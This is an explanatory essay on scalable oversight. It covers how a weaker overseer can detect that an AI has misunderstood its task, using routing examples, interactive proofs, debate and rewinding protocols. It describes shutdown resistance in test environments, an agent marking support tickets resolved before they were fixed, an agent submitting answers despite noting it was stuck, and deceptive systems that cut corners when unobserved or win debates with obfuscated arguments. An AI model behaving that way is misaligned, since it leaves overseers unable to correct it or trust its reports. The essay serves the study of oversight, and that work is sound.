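# Whether a weaker overseer can detect that an AI system has misunderstood its task

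## What does it mean for an AI to misunderstand its task, and for its overseer to be weaker?

Overseeing an AI system means judging its output and rejecting or correcting it where necessary. The overseer may be a person, a program or another AI model. Oversight is easiest when the overseer could have done the task alone, and it gets harder as systems become more capable than the people who judge them. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes as supervising systems that may outperform humans on most of the skills a task needs. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow as the capability gap widens, especially where systems work at machine speed and scale.

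A system that does good work on the wrong task is a particular problem for such an overseer. The intended task is what the overseer wants done, including whatever nobody wrote down. The specification is what the system actually receives, which may be an instruction, a reward, a test suite or a set of examples. The two often differ because people give short instructions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents (systems that carry out many-step work, such as programming, on a user's behalf) and identified 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. It excluded posts about agents that just couldn't do the task.

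### A short route and a long wait

A dispatcher asks a routing system for the best order of deliveries. The van travels 1 km a minute and does not return to the depot. One customer lives 3 km west of the depot, ten live in one building 4 km east of it, and handing over the parcels takes negligible time. The dispatcher wants short waits for customers, but the system interprets "best" as the fewest kilometres.

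| Order | Distance | Wait in the west | Wait in the east | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West first | 10 km | 3 min | 10 min | 9.4 min |
| East first | 11 km | 11 min | 4 min | 4.6 min |

So the system sends the van west. A dispatcher who checked this route by itself would find no errors, since no route is shorter. The fault shows up when someone compares its mean wait with that of the other order. The mean wait is (3 + 10 × 10) / 11 = 9.4 minutes if the van goes west first, and (10 × 4 + 11) / 11 = 4.6 minutes in the other order.

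The dispatcher doesn't have to be good at routing to do this. Twenty separate stops allow about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and nobody will find the best one by hand, but one alternative with a shorter mean wait is enough to show that the proposed route is not the one the dispatcher wanted. Failing to think of a better alternative shows very little. The dispatcher also has to compare the routes by mean wait, the intended measure, because the alternative is longer in kilometres and would look worse if judged by distance.

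Detecting the misunderstanding also depends on where the customers are. If the ten customers are in the west and the one is in the east, going west first gives both the shortest route, at 10 km, and the shortest mean wait, at 3.6 minutes. A system that minimises distance and one that minimises waits would propose the same route for that day's orders, so an overseer could not tell them apart by examining it.

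### Four causes of a bad output

The westward route could have come about in at least four ways, and they leave different traces.

If the system aimed at short waits but searched badly, its routes will tend to be poor by any measure, including kilometres, and will stay poor after the dispatcher spells out the goal. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that separates lack of skill from other causes of failure. Annotators took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five details in each, for instance by asking for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. With every detail supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86.0%. When the details were withheld but the models had a tool for asking about them, the figures fell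 to 39.3% and 5.3%, a drop that lack of skill cannot explain.

Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that nobody could pass without the missing details, but an agent that goes ahead without them may not have misunderstood its task. In 45% of the cases they classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

A second possibility is misspecification. Perhaps the dispatcher's company scores routes by distance. Then the fault is in the specification, and a person can find it by reading the specification, without examining the system. Any other capable system maximising the same score would also go west. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection had measured an agent on how fast it resolved support tickets, and the agent marked tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that anything was fixed. Mittal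 and colleagues classify this as "deceptive optimization", but the account shows only that the agent did well on the metric its user had picked, and misspecification is enough to explain that.

Misunderstanding, the third cause, means that the system pursues a task other than the intended one without representing it as different. Its outputs are then reliably good by some other measure: the routes consistently do well on distance but poorly on waits. The outputs should also change when someone clarifies the instruction. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes such a case. Models had sometimes resisted shutdown in a test environment from Palisade Research, which can look like self-preservation. DeepMind's interpretability team read the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. When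 the team stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. This result covers one model in one environment, but *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models, also reports that behaviour shifts with the strength and clarity of the instruction.

An overseer who has only a log of the agent's actions can look for a misunderstanding by ruling out other causes of failure. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, has a category for agents that misread the user's intent and pursue the wrong objective. Its checklist has the reader confirm that the main cause was not an invalid tool call, an infrastructure failure or a blocked page.

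The fourth cause is deliberate deception, in which the system represents what the dispatcher wants but aims at something else and conceals the difference. Shah and colleagues give the example of a coding system whose developers reward it for the number of its changes that go live. It learns to cut corners where human reviewers are unlikely to notice. An overseer can look for quality that rises and falls with scrutiny, since a van sent west by a misunderstanding goes west whether or not anybody is watching. Clarifying the instruction is a weaker test for deception, because a deceptive system may comply for as long as it expects to be checked.

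These causes overlap. A vague specification invites misunderstanding, and a reward for the wrong thing can teach a system a wrong task that it then pursues in good faith. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" for harm that a system knowingly causes against its developers' intent, and "mistake" for harm it did not know about, but they use "know" broadly, to cover any reason for the output that lies in the system or its training. A model that training has taught to believe honestly in a harmful course of action is therefore misaligned, while one that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake. A misunderstanding can be of either kind, and the difference affects what an overseer can detect. Examining the system will not reveal that the user is at a funeral, but if the wrong task came from training, an examination can in principle reveal it, which is the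 hope behind what Shah and colleagues call informed oversight.

### Meaning well and knowing what the user wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. A human assistant who is doing their best may still "misunderstand an instruction" or fail to see that a side effect is bad. More knowledge would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned.

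Christiano's example is an assistant who thinks the operator likes apples and goes out to buy some, when the operator prefers oranges. We can describe what the assistant is trying to do in two ways. The *de re* description is "buy apples", which the operator does not want. The *de dicto* description is "do what the operator wants", and the assistant is trying to do that. Christiano's definition uses the *de dicto* reading, so the assistant counts as aligned. He later called this property "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

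On this account, a system can mean well and still be badly informed, and the delivery system may be such a case. The ten customers in the east wait just as long whether or not it means well, but the distinction changes the overseer's position. A well-meaning system has no reason to hide which task it took on, so asking it directly what it was minimising is likely to expose the error, and a correction is likely to last. (Christiano expects such a system to decide for itself whether a clarifying question is worth the interruption, and sometimes to decide wrongly.) If the system isn't trying to do what the overseer wants, the overseer also has to check its answer about what it was minimising.

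Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, since it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to a machine. An overseer who sees only behaviour may also be unable to tell a system that is thoroughly wrong about what the user wants from one that doesn't care, because both can produce the same route. Even a well-intentioned system can misunderstand its user. Christiano has proposed a scheme for training AI with overseers who split up problems and delegate the parts. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a commentary on the scheme, notes that he does not claim the resulting agent will never act on a misunderstanding of its user's commands or values.

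### Four ways of being weaker

"Weaker" covers several conditions, which people often run together, and help with one may be useless for another.

An overseer with less computing power cannot search as widely as the system does. The dispatcher with twenty stops understands the problem and can score any route she is shown, but she cannot go through all the possible orders of the stops. She needs a check that takes much less computation than the search, such as comparing the proposed route with one rival.

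Lack of knowledge is different, because no amount of computing or patience makes up for it. If the system defends its route with a proof in a branch of mathematics that the dispatcher has never studied, she can't check it, however long she spends on it. Anthropic designed an experiment to study this gap, using tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists, and the AI systems of 2022, fail. Comparing the non-specialists' answers with the specialists' then shows whether some form of assistance has brought the non-specialists closer to the truth. The assistance has to help the overseer understand what she otherwise couldn't. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* describes one form, in which a language model writes a critique of a summary for the human who must judge it. The assistance may also be wrong, and the overseer is poorly placed to tell.

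An overseer can also be weaker because she lacks time. Suppose the system issues 500 routes each morning and the dispatcher needs a minute to check each one. She could check any of them, but checking them all would take over eight hours, so she needs a way to choose which routes to check, or other people to share the work. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* considers an overseer who has between 15 minutes and a day for each input and hands sub-tasks to others. It questions whether people who don't know the material could solve a textbook mathematics problem if each had only 15 minutes with the book. Splitting up the work relieves a shortage of time, but it is an open question whether it also relieves a shortage of knowledge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which considers handing safety research to AI, also separates the two shortages. It distinguishes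 errors that are hard to spot because there is so much research from errors that are impossible to identify because humans cannot follow the arguments.

Finally, the overseer may not see what the system sees. A dispatcher without the addresses cannot compute the waits, no matter how clever she is or how much time she has. She needs more information, which she could get from the order list, the logs, or a phone call to a customer. Sometimes the limit is deliberate. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes a second kind of overseer, who can only receive inputs from a small fixed set, roughly what 10 to 38 words of English can express, because a longer input might contain something that misleads or corrupts the person reading it.

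The overseer usually has some relevant information that the system lacks. She knows that she cares about waiting times, and the system may have no way to find that out. Shah and colleagues mention medical staff who pass on key facts by word of mouth, so an AI system with only the digital records lacks them. An overseer with less computing power, expertise and time than the system can therefore still know a fact that exposes its error.

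### Hit rates, false alarms and base rates

Showing that an overseer can detect misunderstandings requires two numbers, since a single detection is only an anecdote. The hit rate is how often the overseer flags outputs that rest on a misunderstanding, and the false-alarm rate is how often the overseer flags good outputs. Neither rate means much without the other, because an overseer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

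How far to trust a flag depends on a third number, the base rate, which is how common misunderstandings are to begin with. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, and treat every output that does not rest on a misunderstanding as good. The share of flags that are right is then

$$\frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}.$$

If 2% of 1,000 outputs rest on a misunderstanding, 20 are bad and 980 are good. An overseer with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 18 of the bad outputs and 49 of the good ones. Only 18 of her 67 flags, or about 27%, would be correct, even though her hit rate is high and her false-alarm rate is low.

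Raising the hit rate to 100% would increase the share of correct flags only to 29%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would increase it to about 65%. Checking the flagged outputs a second time, at the original hit and false-alarm rates, would increase it to 87%, but only if the second check's errors are independent of the first's, which they won't be if the two overseers share a blind spot.

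Whether 27% is bad depends on how the overseer uses the flags. They work fairly well for choosing which outputs to review, since the overseer reads 67 outputs instead of 1,000 and finds 18 of the 20 errors. Automatically rejecting every flagged output would discard 49 good outputs along with the 18 bad ones.

Most detectors can be adjusted to make fewer errors of one kind, but they then make more of the other. In machine learning, "recall" is the share of real cases a detector catches, and "precision" is the share of its flags that are correct. Mittal and colleagues used a program to pick failure reports out of their Reddit posts, and set its threshold high to favour precision. It had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.66. The recall figure should be treated with some caution, because 70 of the 95 test posts were ones the program had already tagged and only 25 were chosen at random, which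 leaves little chance to count what it missed.

A single hit rate also gives every miss the same weight. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate kinds of agent failure, users thought the kinds they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. These ratings are impressions from 14 to 17 people per kind, and the study did not measure what anyone would catch. If the impressions are roughly right, the two misunderstandings the overseer misses in every thousand outputs will tend to be worse than the eighteen she finds.

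## When can a weaker overseer check an answer it could not have found?

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it, so an overseer can sometimes check an answer that it lacks the computing power to find. The dispatcher with twenty stops, for example, rejected a route after comparing it with just one other. Complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, describes fairly precisely when this works.

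### Certificates

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Theorists treat polynomial time as "fast", although a very high power would be slow in practice. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof, called a certificate, that a computer can check in polynomial time.

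Whether there is a route of at most 40 km through the twenty stops is a question in NP, and the certificate is the route itself. The dispatcher can check it by adding up twenty distances and comparing the total with 40 km, regardless of how the system found the route or whether the system is honest. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker who can answer the question alone can ignore the certificate. Most researchers think the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

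The claim that no route is shorter than 39 km is harder to check. A 38 km route would refute it, but to confirm it she has to rule out every other order of the stops. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that does this for every map, and most theorists believe that none exists. Some maps do allow an easy argument. If all the customers live along one straight road, the van has to reach both ends of it, which sets a minimum distance. People often ask for the best answer, but a weaker overseer can therefore confirm far more easily that an answer is good enough than that it is the best.

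### Checking a product without multiplying

For some problems a checker can do without a certificate if she is willing to use chance. Suppose a system multiplies two tables of numbers (matrices) *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, and returns a table *C*. The schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications, which is a billion for *n* = 1000. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper check. The checker picks a column *r* of *n* random zeros and ones, and tests whether

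$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

She computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and then computes *Cr*. Each step multiplies a table by a single column, which takes *n*² multiplications, so one trial takes about 3 million.

If *C* is the right product, the two sides always agree. If it is wrong, they disagree at least half the time. A small case shows how:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\10&12\end{pmatrix}.$$

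The top row of *C* is wrong. With *r* = (1, 1), the two errors cancel, so both sides equal (10, 22) and the check misses them. With *r* = (1, 0), the left side is (4, 10) and the right side is (5, 10). Of the four possible columns, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) expose the error.

The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. If *C* has a wrong entry in column *j*, we can hold every entry of *r* constant except the *j*th. Switching the *j*th entry of *r* from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, in the wrong entry's row, by a non-zero amount. The difference can't be zero for both values, so at least one of them exposes the error.

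Twenty independent trials let a wrong product through with probability at most 1 in 2^20, just under one in a million. They take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. Without randomness, the fastest known way to check a product is to multiply the tables again, according to Raskhodnikova's lecture course *Randomness in Computing* (2022).

The check has a false-alarm rate of zero and a hit rate above 99.9999%. That hit rate applies to each wrong table separately, however the system produced it, whereas most measured hit rates are averages over whatever errors happened to turn up. It holds only if the system hands over *C* before it learns *r*, because a dishonest system that knew *r* could choose errors that cancel.

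### Asking the system questions

Freivalds' check relies on the structure of multiplication. For harder claims, the checker can question the system, as in an interactive proof. A powerful prover states an answer, and a limited verifier questions the prover before accepting or rejecting the answer. Thaler's *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs* gives two requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a correct answer. Soundness means that the verifier catches a lying prover with high probability, even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

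In a familiar example, a taster claims that two wines differ, but the host can't tell them apart. The host tosses a coin out of the taster's sight to decide which wine to pour, then asks the taster which it is. If the wines are the same, the taster can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. If the taster does get twenty in a row right, the host has good reason to believe the wines differ, even though she still can't taste the difference.

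In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that interaction lets a verifier check answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Such answers include the claim that no shorter route exists. To check that claim, the dispatcher would first write a formula *f* that takes a route coded in bits and gives 1 if the route is valid and shorter than 39 km, and 0 otherwise. The system's claim is then that the values of *f* over all strings of bits add up to 0. She would turn *f* into a polynomial that agrees with the formula on bits but also accepts other numbers, and do all the arithmetic modulo a large prime.

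The prover sends her a polynomial *g* in one variable, which it claims is the sum with the first bit left open. She checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) equals the claimed total. Then she picks a random number *s* and asks the prover to justify the value *g*(*s*) the same way, with the second bit left open. After the last round, random numbers have replaced all the bits, and she computes *f* at that one point herself. If the claimed total is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass her first check. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the false polynomial almost certainly gives a false value at a random *s*, which the prover must then justify in the next round. A false claim therefore almost certainly remains after the last round, and she detects it when she computes *f*.

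The number of rounds grows with the length of the written question, not with the number of routes. But the prover still has to add up *f* over every route, which is why the theory allows it unlimited computing power. Later protocols are "doubly efficient", meaning that the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is faster still. These protocols only cover computations that the prover can feasibly carry out. *Efficient Interactive Proofs for Linear Algebra* (Cormode and Hickey, 2019) applies this kind of protocol to checking matrix operations performed by a cloud service, without redoing them.

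One obstacle to using these proofs for AI oversight is the last step, in which the dispatcher computes *f* at a point made of random numbers. She can do this because she has the formula. If *f* included a step such as "ask a lawyer whether this clause is fair", she could not, because a lawyer can judge a clause but has no answer for a string of numbers that doesn't encode one. Theorists model the lawyer as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect, and a database can be modelled the same way. A proof method "relativises" if its guarantees hold whatever the oracle is. Shamir's method does not relativise. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute considers relativising necessary for an interactive proof to matter to AI safety at all.

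### Setting two systems against each other

Adding a second prover is one way to restore the property. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems defend opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. It showed that debate also reaches every problem in PSPACE, and this result relativises.

If two systems read a contract of 1,024 passages and one reports three faulty passages while the other reports four, a judge can ask each how many are in each half of the contract. Since the totals differ, the counts for at least one half must differ too, and the judge splits that half next. After ten splits, the systems disagree about a single passage, which a lawyer reads. If one system has answered truthfully every time, the lawyer's judgement shows that the other was wrong. Debate also makes it easy to test a claim that no shorter route exists, because an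 opponent that knows a shorter route can name it.

The guarantee fails if both systems are wrong. If the contract has seven faulty passages and neither system reports seven, the lawyer will still pick a winner after reading, but the winner's total will be false. Chen and colleagues say debate requires the provers to have the right incentives and equal computational abilities, and one of them must be truthful. The hope that training will produce a truthful debater also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, an assumption Irving and his co-authors acknowledged.

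The original result also assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) drops that assumption. Its debaters run in polynomial time and its verifier consults the human only a few times, but one debater must still argue for the correct answer.

A truthful debater may be unable to win even against an equally able opponent. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument whose flaw is very hard to find, so the argument is easier to make than to refute. Suppose it supports a false conclusion with a thousand plausible steps, one of them wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument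 of a thousand steps would say the same thing, so the judge learns nothing from the objection.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), again by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, has one system, the prover, break its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of them a probability of being true, and the debate continues on a claim where the prover disputes the estimate. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it no longer has to locate the flaw. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only under a stability assumption, which roughly means that the conclusion must not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims.

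### One untrusted system and a random sample

Chen and colleagues ask whether the overseer can check an answer with only one prover, without assuming it is truthful. She can't do this for computations in general. In 2025 Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no relativising interactive proof covers every computation that consults an oracle. One example of the difficulty is parity, where a computation asks the oracle a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. One false answer reverses the result, so an overseer who has checked 999,999 of the answers still can't be sure the result is right.

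Parity is an unusually fragile computation. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so one wrong answer could change every question after it. The definition therefore counts an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the computation actually asked.

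Suppose the oracle is a person who can say whether any given message in a set of a million customer messages is a complaint. The system claims that more than half are complaints, but only 489,000 are. To support its claim, it has to give false answers about at least 11,001 messages, or more than 1% of them. The simplest of Chen and colleagues' protocols for robust computations works as follows.

1. The verifier has the description of the computation, its input and access to the oracle. The prover runs the whole computation and writes down every question with its answer.
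2. The prover sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of this list. From here on it can't alter an entry without changing the fingerprint.
3. The prover shows that it knows a list which matches the fingerprint and which leads the computation to the claimed output. It does this with a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992, and the verifier doesn't have to read the list.
4. The verifier picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
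5. She puts those questions to the oracle herself, and accepts only if all the answers match.

The division of labour is what makes this work. The third step covers the arithmetic, which involves no oracle, so ordinary proof methods apply. It would not notice if the prover had invented the answers on the list. The last two steps catch that, since a false output needs more than a share ε of false answers. If more than 1% are false, the chance that 300 random checks miss all of them is less than

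$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

so the verifier catches the prover with a probability of about 95%. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, which is 200 here and catches it about 87% of the time, and repeating the protocol reduces the error further.

The number of checks depends on ε, not on the length of the list, so 300 are enough for a million messages or a billion. If only 0.1% of the answers had to be false for the output to be false, the verifier would have to make about 3,000 checks. Taking her own survey would be more work. To tell 48.9% from a majority with the same confidence, she would have to read about 5,600 randomly chosen messages, because she would be estimating a share instead of looking for a single false answer.

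The fingerprint only binds a prover with limited computing power, because one with unlimited power could find a second list with the same fingerprint. Another protocol from Chen and colleagues is safe even against unlimited provers, but the verifier's work grows with the size and depth of the computation, and she needs more checks when questions depend on earlier answers. They also consider oracles that behave like a low-degree polynomial, for which a single query is enough. A database can be put in that form if the verifier can query the polynomial at points that don't correspond to any entry. Human judgement doesn't obviously have such a form, for the same reason that the lawyer could not judge a string of random numbers.

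Chen and colleagues argue that a task which relies on human judgement ought to be robust, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers means little. Robustness would also remove one opportunity for obfuscation, since a single false judgement hidden among thousands could not change the output. But their opening example, labelling a long legal contract, is about as fragile as parity because every passage has to be correct. If one of a thousand passages is faulty, the prover only has to lie once, and checking 300 different passages at random would find the lie 30% of the time.

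Chen and colleagues suggest redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human error, but it does little against a prover who chooses where to lie. With five people for each passage, the prover has to falsify only three of 5,000 answers to change one majority, and 300 checks would find at least one of the three only about 17% of the time. The verifier could instead ask whether nearly all the passages are sound, but in a contract, she may be worried about a single bad clause. They leave open how to make the redundancy idea precise and which realistic tasks are robust.

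### Rewinding the system

An overseer who controls the machine running an AI model can return the model to an earlier state, which the classical verifier could not do. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) builds a protocol on this ability. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model's state, asks a question, restores the snapshot, and asks a different question, which the model answers with no memory of the first.

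This replaces the fingerprint. The prover works out the oracle's answers and a record of the whole computation, then encodes them so that an error anywhere affects many places in the encoded text. It doesn't send this text to the verifier. Each time the verifier wants to read one symbol, she returns the prover to the moment it finished the text. The prover then has no memory of her earlier questions, so it can't fit its replies to them. A prover that makes up its replies as it goes along therefore does no better than one that wrote everything down in advance.

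The verifier reads the description of the computation once and stores a summary. After that, apart from logarithmic factors, her working time for each input grows with the lengths of the input and output and with 1/ε, but no longer with the size of the computation. She makes on the order of 1/ε oracle queries. A cheating prover, even one with unlimited computing power, succeeds at most a third of the time in a single run, and she can reduce that as far as she likes by repeating the run.

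The protocol also avoids cryptography. Guan and colleagues think this is prudent, citing recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would weaken a widely used kind of encryption. However, the protocol requires complete rewinding. The guarantee fails if the model can leave itself notes in a file that the verifier does not restore.

Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their oracle is a small classifier that takes only six pixels of an image and outputs whether they suggest a particular digit. It identifies the right digit in 59.4% of these six-pixel samples. The computation runs the classifier on many random samples from one image and takes the majority result. The table gives medians over up to 50 images.

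| Glimpses in the computation | Oracle queries by the verifier | Time to run the computation directly | Verifier's time compared with a direct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976 times as long |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46 times as long |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.17 times as long |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 times as long |

The number of queries hardly changes because the robustness hardly changes. About 31% of the answers would have to be false before the majority flipped, and the chance that 77 random checks would all miss a share that large is less than 1 in 2^41. The verifier's time compares poorly with a direct run for small computations because Guan and colleagues had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so a direct run only looks them up in a table. If each answer took a large model or a person to produce, the verifier would be faster than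 a direct run at much smaller computation sizes. Saving the verifier time requires more work from the prover, about 60 times that of a direct run for the largest computations.

This experiment demonstrates little more than the resources the protocol requires, as Guan and colleagues say. They picked images whose results were already robust. With a majority this clear, the verifier could have reached the same verdict without a prover by sampling about as many glimpses herself. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers or chooses later questions based on earlier ones, and the experiment includes no such case.

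### When the verifier is a person

In all these protocols the verifier carries out every check without a slip. People do not. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what happens when a person questions a language model about a claim and sometimes makes mistakes. For each check they need two numbers: *q*, the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly, and *c*, the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. If botched checks always let the claim through, a false claim passes with probability at most

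$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The person keeps a score that starts at 1, divides it by *q̄* after every passed check, and rejects the claim at the first failure. She accepts the claim only when the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below 5% no matter how the model adapts its answers to her questions.

Zhang and colleagues apply it to Freivalds' check, where *q* is one half. If a person does each check correctly about 99% of the time, every pass roughly doubles the score. Four passes bring it to about 15 and five to about 31, so five are enough to meet the target. Multiplying the tables directly would be an exact test, but it takes more mental effort. In their example, the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so the chance of accepting a false product is guaranteed only to be at most 6.2%, which misses the target. This comparison depends on guesses about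 mental effort. If direct multiplication were half as taxing as they assume, it would meet the target too.

More checks also mean more chances to reject a correct answer. Suppose a person reviews a conference schedule with 100 requirements by checking one at random each time. A schedule with a single conflict passes each check with a probability of at least 99%. If she carries out 90% of her checks correctly, she needs 332 passes in a row to reach a score of 20. The guaranteed chance that a faultless schedule passes all 332 checks is almost zero, because the guarantee covers only reviews in which she makes no mistakes.

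Only questions with a known chance of exposing an error add to the score. Asking the model to explain itself may help the verifier decide where to look, but it doesn't count as evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested no people. In their simulations with free-form questioning, a language model played the verifier, and the results varied widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32.1% of another model's false first answers unchanged and only 25.0% of its true ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5, accepted 36.9% of the false answers and 73.5% of the true ones. Neither verifier used checks with a known chance of catching an error, so the questioning provided no guarantee in either case.

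### The right answer to which question?

These methods all establish that an output is correct for some stated computation. The opening of Thaler's textbook, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023), describes the aim as guaranteeing that an untrusted prover correctly performed a requested computation. A misunderstanding is often an error about which computation was wanted. Suppose an analyst asks for "the product of the two tables" and wants each entry of one multiplied by the matching entry of the other. The system returns the matrix product, and Freivalds' check on *AB* passes all twenty times. Similarly, a correct proof that the westward delivery route is the shortest would not help the ten customers waiting in the east.

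The protocols can still catch some misunderstandings. If the dispatcher writes down that the mean wait must not exceed five minutes, a system that has minimised distance instead can't get its westward route accepted. The verifier's description determines what counts as correct, however the system interpreted the task. This protects the overseer when the system misreads a correct description, but not when the description contains an error or leaves out something she never thought to include.

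Describing a task can take far less skill than doing it, as the one-line limit on the mean wait shows. The overseer also doesn't have to put everything into formulas, because the oracle can be her own judgement. If the computation includes questions to her about whether she would sign each clause, it draws on preferences that she could never have written out. But the protocol can only sample from questions included in the computation, so if none of them is about waiting times, random checks will never cover that subject, however many are made.

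The problem is worse if the AI system also writes the description. Software can check a formal proof with certainty, and language models can turn informal arguments into formal ones, but the formal theorem may not match the original claim. Zhang and colleagues exclude this mismatch from their guarantees, which cover only the formalised claim. An overseer who doesn't know enough to write the formal version may not know enough to notice that it is wrong.

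Chen and colleagues end with the same gap. Their verifier knows which computation she wants but is too weak to run it. They list the case where she also has no description of the computation as an open problem, and they connect it with training an AI to do things that people can't. The verifier in Guan and colleagues' October protocol also begins by reading the description. It isn't obvious what soundness would mean without one. A sound protocol rarely accepts a wrong output, but without a description the overseer can only use her own judgement to decide which outputs are wrong.

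## What if the AI and the overseer have different tasks in mind?

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes what the customer wanted. Interactive proofs are a method of verification, so they certify that a result meets its specification just as reliably when the specification describes the wrong task.

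Suppose a shop manager wants to send one letter to every customer who ordered in both May and June. She asks a programming system to "find the shared elements from two lists". *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses this request as an example of ambiguity. The answer could be a set, which contains each name once, or a multiset, which keeps repeats. If Ana ordered twice in each month, the set lists her once and the multiset lists her twice. The system chooses the multiset, writes a formal specification for it, and delivers a program with a proof that the program meets the specification. The proof is correct and proof-checking software accepts it, but Ana gets two letters instead of one.

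Verification compares two written things, while validation compares a written thing with what the manager has in mind. Software therefore can't do all of the validation. At some point the manager has to look at something and decide whether it is what she meant, and her chance of noticing the mistake depends on what she looks at.

### Bringing out a hidden reading

The manager can most easily check the system's restatement of the task. If the system writes "I will return the names that appear in both lists", she will approve, because the sentence fits both readings. "I will return the names in both lists, keeping repeats" would alert her to the misunderstanding. So a restatement helps only if its wording shows which reading the system has adopted, and a system that hasn't noticed the ambiguity has no particular reason to word it that way.

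Sample outputs are more concrete, and she can judge them without reading any code. But a sample from two months in which nobody ordered twice looks the same under both readings. She needs a distinguishing case, an input for which the readings call for different outputs, such as two short lists that each contain Ana twice. The manager sees Ana's name twice in the output and objects.

The system could also point out that the request doesn't specify what to do with repeats. This requires very little of the manager but more of the system, which has to notice that there was a choice to make.

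### Fifty-nine random checks or one chosen case

Suppose the two readings give the same output for 95% of the lists the shop will process. If the manager checks *n* randomly chosen outputs, the chance that none shows a difference is 0.95^*n*. This is about 5.1% for 58 checks and 4.8% for 59, so she needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference. The number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the share of cases on which the readings differ, so rarer differences take more checks, as with the random checks on a prover's list of answers.

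These figures assume that she recognises a wrong output whenever she sees one. If she overlooks half of the duplicated names, she needs 119 checks instead of 59. The random sample must also come from the kind of cases the program will handle, and a sample from a quiet spring may contain fewer repeat orders than one from December.

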